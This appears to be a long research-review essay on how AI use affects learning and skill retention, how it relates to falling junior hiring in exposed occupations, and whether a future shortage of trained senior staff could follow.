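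Outside the lab, many students do seem to use AI to spend less time on their work. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, college students' time on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. In separate data from placement tests, time on word problems also fell in unsupervised tests but not in supervised ones.

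Relative to graph problems, the odds that students would answer word problems correctly fell by 25 percent in supervised tests and rose by 85 percent in unsupervised ones. It is hard to think of anything except outside help that would cause both changes. But Rismanchian and colleagues did not randomise anything or observe who used AI. The supervised estimate comes from only 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2 to 44 percent.

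At work, the employer decides how to use the time AI saves. A junior analyst who finishes a valuation in an hour instead of a day could spend the afternoon checking how the AI reached its figure. But if her manager gives her seven more valuations to do, she may finish all eight without understanding any of the companies.

### Good work that hides weak learning

A manager usually sees only the work people do with AI. In the Middlebury experiment, students who had AI write their essays got grades 1.5 standard deviations higher than students without AI. A week later, when they had to write alone, the advantage was gone. This result comes from only about six students, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. But Wu and colleagues found the same problem in their puzzles, where people's speed and accuracy with AI overstated how well they would do alone.

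Learners can misjudge the effect too. Middlebury students who had worked without AI guessed that using it would have raised their score in the second test by 25.5 percentage points, but the actual gain was 3.9 points.

Coding agents make it even harder to judge a person from the finished work, because they edit a program directly instead of suggesting code in a chat. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. One group had an agent, and the other had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

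Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the game's requirements. But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than students with the chatbot when Balepur and colleagues asked them what their own code contained and how it worked. With the agent, weaker programmers produced code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but understood it less well, and a manager reviewing the finished games could not have told the two groups apart.

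Everyone then had to add features to their game with only the limited chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but only because they started with better code, and they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that. Students who pasted in the instructions and accepted every change automatically tended to understand the least. Even so, students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

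This trial is the closest to the way many programmers now work, but it measured whether people understood one program, not whether they became better programmers. The comparison group also had some AI help, so the gap might be larger if compared with people working without AI. Newer agents can write far longer programs, and a junior programmer may read only a small part of one.

### Lawyers, and a test after three months

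Most people in these experiments were students or volunteers, but a trial by MIT economist David Autor and colleagues followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, describes an AI tool for drafting and criticising patent claims, the sentences that define what an inventor owns. The lawyers also got training in using it. Some of the investigators worked at Google or on its behalf.

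*Human Advancement* (2026), in the newsletter The Signal, reports that lawyers with AI produced work that was 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90 days, with junior lawyers improving the most. When everyone then worked without AI, the lawyers who had used it still did 0.32 better on average. Senior lawyers kept a gain of 0.45. Among the juniors, more did well and more did badly than in the group without AI. Contractor and Reyes also report that unaided work improved among the senior lawyers but not among the juniors.

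The juniors' work improved most while they had AI, but unlike the seniors, they as a group kept none of the improvement afterwards. According to The Signal, the researchers think that people may need some expertise before they can turn AI's help into lasting skill. A senior lawyer who sees an unusual phrase in the AI's draft can work out why it is better than her own, while a junior may not see why. If the researchers are right, juniors need some practice without AI before they can learn much from it.

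Other explanations are possible. The juniors who did well may have used the tool differently, and the training may account for some of the benefit. The juniors were only part of a group of 133, so the trial could have missed a modest average gain. It does not show that AI made junior lawyers worse on average.

Two other trials are more encouraging for beginners. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues. Law students who used AI early in a legal analysis did better later without it, which surprised the researchers. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people wrote an email about a problem at work, some with AI, and then explained the problem's root cause to an imaginary boss without it. Contractor and Reyes report that less educated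 people kept some of their gains. Both trials tested people soon after they had used AI, so they show that beginners can learn something from it, but not that they can build the skills for a whole career that way.

### The years nobody has followed

No experiment has followed novices at work for the years it takes to become senior. The patent trial lasted three months. Fan knows of no system for measuring how sustained use of AI affects what learners can do on their own.

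Results from short trials can't be reliably extrapolated to longer periods, because small losses might accumulate or disappear. A programmer who never quite understood Trio may find each new library harder, or she may learn Trio properly the first time a serious fault forces her to, and catch up within a week. Results also conflict among the trials that tested people again later. The Middlebury students still had some of their gain after a week, but Fan describes a trial with 120 people in which those with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

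A trial lasting years would be hard to run. Few firms would keep AI from half their new staff for that long, and few of those staff would accept it. People would change jobs, perhaps more often if they felt they were learning little, and the AI would change several times before the trial ended.

Firms could instead give all their juniors AI and vary how they use it. Fan proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to their results on tests taken without AI, and randomising whether the AI offers answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of the person's own attempt. A law firm could randomly assign half its new associates to read each contract before they see the AI's version, and the other half to read it afterwards. Every six months, it could give both groups the same unfamiliar contract to review alone. The first results would come years before any of the associates were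 up for partnership, early enough for the firm to change its training while they were still juniors.

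## What payroll and hiring data show about junior jobs

Firms can test ways of training juniors only if they hire some. US firms have been hiring fewer young people into the occupations where AI can do the most, and economists have argued since 2025 over how much of the decline is due to AI.

The most widely quoted figures come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to count workers month by month. The three Stanford economists first published the study in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision adds almost a year of data.

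### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms that appear in the payroll records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a company switching payroll providers doesn't look like a change in employment. That leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers in any month. They rank occupations by AI exposure and split them into five groups. Their main ranking uses ratings, made with GPT-4, of how far a language model could take over each of an occupation's tasks. A second ranking, from Anthropic, is based on how many conversations with its model Claude concern those tasks, so it reflects actual use. The two rankings give similar results.

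OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and had grown by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they had 89 at the end, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the other occupations. That 19 percent is the study's headline figure.

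Growth in other jobs accounts for about half of that gap. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2 percent, while employment across all ages in the sample rose by 6 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups.

The 19 percent gap comes from a simple comparison of head counts. On that measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in eleven months. The first version of the study reported 13 percent and a later one 16 percent, but those figures aren't comparable with the 19 percent because they came from a regression that controlled for changes affecting each firm as a whole.

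Pay has hardly changed. Base salary trends were similar in occupations more and less exposed to AI, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

### Fewer hires, and in which jobs

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. In ADP's records, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* similarly traces the fall in employment mainly to fewer people moving into work from outside the workforce, a group that includes many new graduates. Juniors who already had jobs have mostly kept them and can go on learning, but those who would have been hired after them have lost the chance to practise.

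Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared employment growth with how people use AI in each occupation. Anthropic sorts conversations by whether the user hands a task over to Claude or works through it with Claude's help. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment growth for 22 to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was about 4 points for 26 to 30-year-olds and indistinguishable from zero for most older groups. Working through tasks with Claude had no clear relation to young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But Claude's users are not a random sample of employers, and a person who hands over a task in a chat may not work for a firm that has stopped hiring.

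The researchers also scored each occupation on codified knowledge, measured mainly by the formal education it requires, and on tacit knowledge, measured mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it requires. Employment grew more slowly for young people in occupations that depend heavily on codified knowledge, and faster for mid-career and senior workers in occupations that depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

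This is what one would expect if AI replaces what people learn from books and makes experience more valuable. But the scores are crude. After adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant but the result for codified knowledge does not, which is unsurprising because education makes up so much of the codified knowledge score. Neither result shows how experienced workers acquired their tacit knowledge, or whether they could have acquired it another way.

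### What else could have caused it

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not measured the effect of AI. Adjusting for education shrinks their result most. In their preferred sample, young people's employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but only 9 points less after the adjustment. In another version of the sample, the adjusted gap is 6 points and could be due to chance. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be replacing what graduates learn, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is safer to treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as a range.

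The exposed occupations were also on an unusual path before ChatGPT. They did well in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young people's employment in them, relative to the least exposed occupations, was about 13 points higher than in 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. The pandemic gain was roughly gone by November 2022, so its reversal cannot explain the years of decline that followed, but a longer trend might.

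The gap is also much larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the ADP sample and only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree closely on professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's data and 21 in the survey. They disagree mostly about education, health and public administration. ADP's figures are therefore a fair guide to law firms, banks and software companies, but a poor one to the whole country. Some of the missing juniors may also have found work at small new firms, which the ADP sample hardly covers.

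Remote work might also explain the link between AI and junior hiring, because the jobs people can do from home are often the jobs AI can help with. Adjusting for remote work makes little difference in the ADP data, but *Will AI Replace Juniors* cites research using other data where the adjustment weakened the link considerably.

### The dispute over interest rates

The sharpest criticism came from Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, in *Looking for the Ladder*. They point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released and just as the Federal Reserve began its steepest rise in interest rates for forty years. In software and customer service, almost half of the decline reported in the first version of *Canaries* had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT with the security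 guarantees large companies want.

Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how an ordinary hiring freeze can look as if it targets young workers. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and it neither hires nor dismisses anyone for a year, the group aged 22 to 25 loses its oldest members and gains no new 22-year-olds, so it shrinks by a quarter. Every other age group stays the same size because younger colleagues move up into it. This explains why employment falls first among the youngest workers. It explains the gap between occupations only if hiring fell more sharply in those more exposed to AI, which they believe happened.

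Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. In the August revision, adjusting for that sensitivity does not change the 18-point gap. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss what happened to software firms in 2022.

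They concede that other factors probably caused at least part of the fall in employment among exposed young workers before 2024. When they allow for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline becomes statistically significant only in that year. This seems the fairest reading of both sides. Interest rates are a good explanation for the decline in 2022 and much of 2023, but they don't explain well why the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

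Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, compares industries within states, using US government records that link workers to their employers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Changes in monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. Tucker also finds some signs that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, so the remaining three-quarters is not an estimate of AI's effect.

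By early 2025 the hiring rate in these industries had largely recovered because the workforce had shrunk, but the lost jobs had not come back. An employer with 80 young workers that hires 32 a year has the same hiring rate as one with 100 that hires 40.

### Firms that adopted AI

Exposure scores describe occupations, and a firm full of exposed jobs may not use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compare firms instead. They searched almost 200 million US job advertisements for jobs that involved building generative AI into the firm's work, and classed a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one. They found 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 firms. They used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior employment at each firm.

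According to the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopters fell by about 9 percent relative to other firms in the six quarters from the start of 2023. Senior employment kept growing as it had for years. The junior decline was concentrated in exposed occupations. It also appears when the researchers align firms by the date of their first AI advertisement, and is about 8 percent after two years.

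Again the cause was less hiring. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter than they otherwise would have. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a fall of about 80 percent, which is misleading because they divide by the average for all firms, about five junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and averaged about 30 hires a quarter, roughly half of them junior, so their junior hiring fell by closer to 25 percent. Fewer juniors also left, which offset about 25 percent of the fall in hiring.

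Promotions rose only slightly. Before 2023, about 0.82 percent of juniors moved up to a senior post each quarter, and AI adoption added 0.033 percentage points, or one extra promotion every nine months in a firm with 1,000 juniors. Afrouzi and colleagues' model links early promotion to an economy where workers learn slowly, but a change this small is not evidence of slow learning, or that AI is turning juniors into seniors faster.

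After ChatGPT's release, the tasks AI does best became less common in junior job advertisements at firms that adopted AI, though this result is only marginally significant. There was no such fall in senior advertisements, and tasks that had mostly belonged to seniors did not move into junior ones. Juniors therefore seem to be losing practice at their old tasks without getting harder ones to replace them. However, *Will AI Replace Juniors* cites a study of software vacancies in which employers asked for more experience and problem solving in the remaining junior posts. Both findings could be true if employers now want more capable juniors for much the same jobs.

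Junior employment at firms that adopted AI began to fall in early 2023, too soon for most of them to have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, since leaving a post empty is cheaper than dismissing someone later. This explanation would answer part of the Google economists' objection about timing, but Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test it. If firms expected too much of AI, they may resume some of that hiring.

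Adopters are also bigger than other firms, employ more senior staff and are more often in technology, which could affect the comparison. Hosseini and Lichtinger checked that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to earlier surprises in interest rates, but no such check can rule out every difference.

### A natural experiment with GitHub Copilot

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) gets round this problem by using the timing of companies' contract reviews with GitHub. Large companies store their code with GitHub and review the contract on a fixed schedule. When GitHub launched a business version of its AI coding assistant, Copilot, in January 2023, it was easier for companies to buy it at their next review than to bring in lawyers and security staff specially. The companies had fixed their review dates before Copilot existed, so those with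 early reviews should be much like those with late ones, except that they were likely to get Copilot sooner.

A year after their review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting for one. The researchers use this difference to estimate Copilot's effect on companies that bought it because of the review. Hiring of technical staff fell by 29 percent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39, and hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent. Hiring did not fall for experienced software engineers or for technical jobs that involve less coding, and departures did not rise. The budgeting that goes on around a review was probably not the cause, because reviews held before Copilot's launch did not affect technical hiring and later reviews did not affect the hiring of accountants.

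This is the best evidence so far that AI itself reduces junior hiring, but it also shows that AI caused only part of the decline in hiring. Monthly hiring at companies that never adopted Copilot also fell, from 2.7 to 1.8 percent of staff between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider problems in these occupations.

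Before Copilot, 72 percent of junior technical hires went into jobs that were mostly coding, and the researchers estimate that adoption cut this to 52 percent. Beginners could still enter technical work, but more of them did so through jobs such as running systems, where they would learn different skills. The experienced engineers whom companies hired had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. These companies wanted more experienced engineers but gave fewer people their first experience, so they depended on others to train the engineers they hired.

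The study covers large companies and one tool, and its data end in June 2025, before coding agents that write whole programs had spread through big firms. Dillon works for Microsoft, but a finding that the company's product reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help sell it. Young engineers whom these companies did not hire may have gone to smaller ones, so the 40 percent figure can't be applied to the whole profession.

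### Countries where the effect is hard to find

Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers reported benefits. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the paper finds no effect on earnings or hours and rules out one larger than 2 percent. Employers had reorganised tasks instead. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that an earlier version found falling employment among Danes early in their careers, but no sign that AI was driving it.

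The Danish data may stop too soon to show an effect. They end in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and the American decline, after adjusting for how each firm was doing overall, became clear only that year. The Norwegian evidence is harder to discount. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers used three methods and found no evidence that young workers there are particularly vulnerable to AI, although 35 percent of Norwegian workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe.

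*Will AI Replace Juniors* reviews several more studies. One found a decline among young workers in Sweden. Another found a negative but statistically insignificant link in Germany, which its researchers attributed mainly to the recession. A third, covering 110 economies, found that job advertisements fell in exposed occupations, but no more for juniors than for seniors. In South Korea, IT vacancies fell by 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4 percent of them were for beginners, according to *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026). Leading technology companies there had stopped recruiting graduates in yearly cohorts. The paper cautions that it is hard to show AI was the cause.

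The job market for American beginners had not improved by 2026. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6 percent early in the year, up 1.6 points in three years. *The Capability Transfer* quotes figures from the job site Indeed showing that entry-level vacancies were 7.5 percent lower in May than a year earlier, while senior vacancies were 14.7 percent higher. People with more than ten years' experience submitted 30 percent of the applications for entry-level jobs, so graduates can lose junior posts to experienced applicants as well as to automation. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* suggests that weak hiring across the economy may be the main problem.

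### Simple and complex junior work

If firms are cutting junior jobs because the tasks are simple, juniors who do harder work should be safer. *Will AI Replace Juniors*, published in November 2026, tested this with managers at 1,435 German firms. Each manager imagined needing extra capacity for years to come. For half, the work was simple, such as maintaining data or answering routine enquiries. For the others, it was beginners' work that required judgment, such as preparing advice for a particular customer. The managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a junior.

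The average was 3.2 for simple work and about half a point lower for complex work. Managers rated the importance of having a person check the AI's output above 4 out of 5 for both kinds of work, and slightly higher for complex work. Because assignment was random, the kind of task clearly changed the answers. But the answers are intentions, and the shift was modest, so many managers were still willing to consider AI for complex junior work.

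Before reading the scenario, 31 percent of German managers who needed juniors expected AI to reduce their hiring of them over the next two years, while 25 percent expected it to reduce hiring of experienced staff. Most expected no change in either. On average, managers expect to hire somewhat fewer of both, so they are not planning to replace juniors with seniors.

Giving juniors complex work would protect their jobs, but it may not train them as well as starting with simple work did, because they would have to learn basic judgment some other way. In the trial with patent lawyers, juniors on average kept none of the improvement that AI had brought to their work.

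### When a shortage of seniors would show

Imagine a firm that hires 100 juniors a year and loses 10 percent of each cohort annually. After ten years, 100 × 0.9^10, or about 35, remain. If the firm hires only 81, about 28 remain. (The figure of 81 borrows the 19 percent gap for illustration. That gap compares numbers employed and does not measure the fall in hires.)

The table shows what happens after the firm cuts its intake from 100 to 81 and keeps it there, with people leaving at the same rate as before. Senior staff are those who have been at the firm for at least ten years.

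| Years since the cut | Juniors hired that year | People reaching ten years' service | All seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 35 | 349 |
| 5 | 81 | 35 | 349 |
| 10 | 81 | 28 | 342 |
| 15 | 81 | 28 | 318 |
| 20 | 81 | 28 | 303 |

The number of seniors stays the same for almost ten years. It drops by 2 percent in the tenth year, which a manager would hardly notice, and is only 13 percent lower after twenty years. The firm saves on junior salaries from the start. If it sees the problem in year 15 and goes back to hiring 100 juniors, the first full cohort reaches ten years' service in year 25. American junior hiring weakened in 2022 and 2023, so on this timetable a healthy supply of seniors in 2026 is no evidence against a later shortage.

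But a small change in these assumptions would eliminate the shortage. If 8.1 percent of each cohort left every year instead of 10, 81 hires would still produce 35 seniors. This is plausible because young workers have been leaving their jobs less often. The firm could also hire seniors from elsewhere, though a whole profession cannot. Even with 10 percent leaving each year, the 28 who remain might be enough if AI lets each senior do more. However, those 28 may have learned less than the 35 would have, and payroll records would not show the difference.

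Some of the missing juniors may enter the profession later. A graduate who can't find a programming job at 23 might find one at 27 and become senior at 37 instead of 33. ADP's records will eventually show whether this happens. In June 2026, most workers aged 26 to 30 had been old enough to start their careers before hiring fell, and the gap between the most and least exposed occupations in that age group was only about 5 points, which could be due to chance. By 2030, the group will consist of people who were 22 to 26 in 2026. If the gap is then as wide as it was at 22 to 25, the missing juniors will not have entered the profession later.

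## Whether senior roles will still need people who learned by doing the work

Hiring fewer juniors leads to a shortage only if employers still need seniors with the same kind of training ten or fifteen years later. They may not need them if AI acquires the judgment that junior work used to build, or if people can learn to supervise AI without doing the work first. Timing also matters, because a profession that stops training people cannot quickly start again.

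### From rules to examples

Machine learning can do some tasks that experts are unable to explain. Earlier software could not, because a programmer had to spell out every step. It could calculate depreciation, for example, but tacit knowledge seemed to protect skilled work from computers. In machine learning, developers give a system many examples, and it adjusts until its answers match them. Polanyi's standard case of tacit knowledge was recognising a face, and a system trained on labelled photographs can do that without anyone describing the face to it.

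Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found signs that AI can pick up the habits of skilled workers. They studied 5,172 customer support agents, most in the Philippines, who answered questions for a company that sells software to small American businesses. From late 2020 the company gave some agents an AI assistant that read each chat and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on past conversations, labelled with their outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. The best agents did things that are hard to put in a manual, such as asking more questions before diagnosing the problem, or calming an annoyed customer.

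Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before and did slightly worse on quality. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, except in a small pilot, so the study relies on comparing agents before and after they got it. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that Alibaba assigned a similar assistant at random, and its weaker agents also gained the most.

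Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond also measured how similar agents' messages were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among agents with the AI assistant, the similarity between weaker and stronger agents' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Before AI, an individual agent's messages scored 0.67 when compared from one month to the next, so the weaker agents moved about halfway to sounding like the stronger ones. A change in what customers asked about could explain some of the increase.

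The assistant sometimes broke down for a few minutes to a few hours. During these breakdowns, agents who had used it for only a month worked hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months still finished chats faster. This improvement appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, which suggests that other agents learned some of the top agents' skill from the assistant. The evidence is thin, though, because breakdowns were rare and not random, and the researchers could measure only how long chats lasted, not whether agents solved the problem.

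### Where the examples come from

Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) describes customer service as largely information retrieval, where the answer already exists and the hard part is finding it. That understates the skill of calming a customer, but the job suits AI unusually well. The company had recorded millions of chats, and it usually knew within an hour whether the agent had solved the problem. Zhang's senior partner, who walks away from a merger because the other side's managers seem to be hiding something, may make only a few such decisions a year. Nobody records most of what she noticed, and if the deal never happens, she may never learn whether she was right.

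AI that learns from experts also needs them to keep producing examples. In the call center, the top agents followed more and more of the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Those chats were also used to train the assistant, so later versions may have had less to learn from them. *The Capability Transfer* points to a larger case, the website Stack Overflow, where programmers posted more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models, but the models were trained partly on the site's questions and answers, and programmers now ask the models instead.

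AI that writes code can partly do without Stack Overflow because it can run the code and check whether it works, but AI cannot test a contract clause that way.

### A model that chose experiments better than experts

AI can also outperform experts when it gets quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of what AI researchers call research taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret results. It set eight problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. A human expert or an AI model decided which experiments to run, and everyone used the same separate coding agent to run them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

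Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months.

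The experts were still better at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. None of the 540 final submissions sampled from the models contained a component new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

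All eight problems came with a quick and accurate score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With only four problems, that drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so the test did not measure the ability to choose good ones, which is part of research taste.

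*IdeaTaste* (2026) examined what AI would choose to work on by collecting more than 90,000 research proposals from six language models and comparing them with what researchers went on to publish. The models reached only 18 percent of the human level at matching those ideas. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that the mismatch was not a sign of originality. AI therefore still seems worse than an expert at deciding which line of experiments to pursue, even though it can now run one more efficiently.

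### Can people check work they have never done?

Brookings argues that people can direct AI well because they learned their work without it. A lawyer, for example, learned to spot the problem in a contract by working through cases alone, making mistakes and being corrected. AI lets beginners skip that stage. If this is right, today's productivity gains depend on a generation of experts that firms are no longer replacing.

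Others think people can learn to check and direct work without first doing it. A conductor can direct an orchestra without being able to play most of its instruments, and an editor can improve a report of a trial without having practised law. But conductors have usually played an instrument, and editors have usually written. These examples suggest that a supervisor needs some related practice, but not years in every job she supervises.

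Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe an accountant at a restaurant chain, whom they call Maya. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue report in Power BI, a data program she had never used. She had ChatGPT write the code, and at first nothing worked. Then she began asking it to teach her the steps, and compared every result with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. She noticed when it returned figures for a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for.

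Maya supervised programming without being a programmer, but she had 15 years of experience in restaurant accounting and knew roughly what the answers should be. Her case suggests that a supervisor needs to understand what the work is for more than how to produce it. But her spreadsheet checks would not have caught code that gave the right totals this year but would fail once the chain opened a restaurant abroad. Her case is also a single success from a consulting project that one of the researchers led, so it cannot show how often people like Maya miss errors.

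Hands-on experience may not be enough either. Brookings cites an experiment in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group did about 19 percentage points worse when they used AI on a problem it could not solve. Brookings attributes this to their lack of expertise in the subject. But they had learned their work before such AI existed, and that did not protect them.

Part of the difficulty may be that people stop doubting. *The Capability Transfer* reports experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people could answer a question or say they didn't know. In one experiment, people without AI said they didn't know 35 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent when AI advice appeared automatically. The researchers chose questions on which the advice was nearly always wrong, so the results may not apply to a tool that is usually right.

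For beginners, Rousse and Scapini propose what they call AI-calibrated apprenticeship. A new accountant would do some reconciliations by hand and compare AI's work with known examples while a mentor explained its mistakes. This is less strict than Toyota's rule that workers must master a job by hand before automating it. Nobody has yet tested whether it produces people who can check AI as well as someone with Maya's background.

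*The Capability Transfer* lists three ways a junior can find out that AI was wrong: a senior tells her, the consequences appear later, or she does the task herself and compares. A firm could also give her a collection of past cases with known errors. An expert would have to assemble and update it, but one collection could train many juniors. A profession that trained people this way would still need experts, though perhaps far fewer.

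### Mistakes that are rare but not random

How much checking AI needs depends on its reliability, which can be very different from its best performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. At least one model had already got each question wrong, and the questions came in groups of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, but when a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, the average success rate was 86 percent.

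If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 61 percent of groups (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The actual rate was much higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in particular questions. Across all the models, visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers.

This is encouraging for teaching supervision directly, because a supervisor can learn where a model tends to fail and check those places more carefully. But counting the mugs in the picture takes no special training, whereas a supervisor who knows that AI often misreads termination clauses still has to recognise when it has misread one.

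More reliable AI is also harder to check in one way. Bainbridge pointed out that people cannot keep paying attention when almost nothing goes wrong, and a lawyer who has approved 200 correct summaries may not read the next one closely, even with years of junior work behind them.

### How long a senior takes to train

*The Capability Transfer* assumes that a junior needs 10.4 years of unaided practice to become senior. This figure comes from a simple learning rule. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and each year a person closes part of the remaining gap, at a rate κ. The time needed to get from an entry level E to a senior level S is then

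T = ln[(1 − E)/(1 − S)]/κ.

The paper assumes that E is 0.2, S is 0.9 and κ is 0.2, so the training time T is ln(8)/0.2, or 10.4 years. If κ were 0.3, training would take 6.9 years, and if it were 0.1, almost 21.

AI has improved much faster than juniors advance to senior posts, at least in experimental research. By Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, GPT-4 had about 3 percent of an expert's efficiency in 2023, and Opus 5.5 had 230 percent in 2026. On the 10.4-year timetable, a junior who started when GPT-4 appeared would be less than a third of the way to a senior post. AI's efficiency has recently doubled every three months, but this trend is a poor guide to the next decade because it would mean about 40 doublings.

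### If AI is ready before the shortage

Suppose that by 2030 AI could do nearly everything a law partner does. A fall in hiring that began in 2022 or 2023 would hardly have reduced the number of experienced lawyers by then, so firms would never need the associates they had not hired. The associates they did hire would have spent years preparing for jobs that were disappearing.

Some senior roles might survive because clients want a person to be responsible for the work. Rousse and Scapini argue that anyone who delivers work promises to stand behind it and fix it if it fails, and that people should not hand this responsibility over completely to AI. A firm could give that role to someone who had never done the work, but that person would be vouching for work they could not judge.

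The larger risk is that people stop learning and then either AI stalls, as in the worst case for Ide's AI assistants, or the work changes. *The Capability Transfer* simulates a change in 2040, such as new regulation, that makes a quarter of a firm's work unfamiliar to AI. In 2052 the firm is still losing output equal to 16 percent of its work. Without the change, the loss is about 9 percent in 2050.

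### If the shortage comes first

In the same paper's main scenario, the firm has too few seniors from 2032. The lost output grows from 1.5 percent of the firm's work in 2035 to 9 percent by 2050, or to 26 percent with more capable AI agents.

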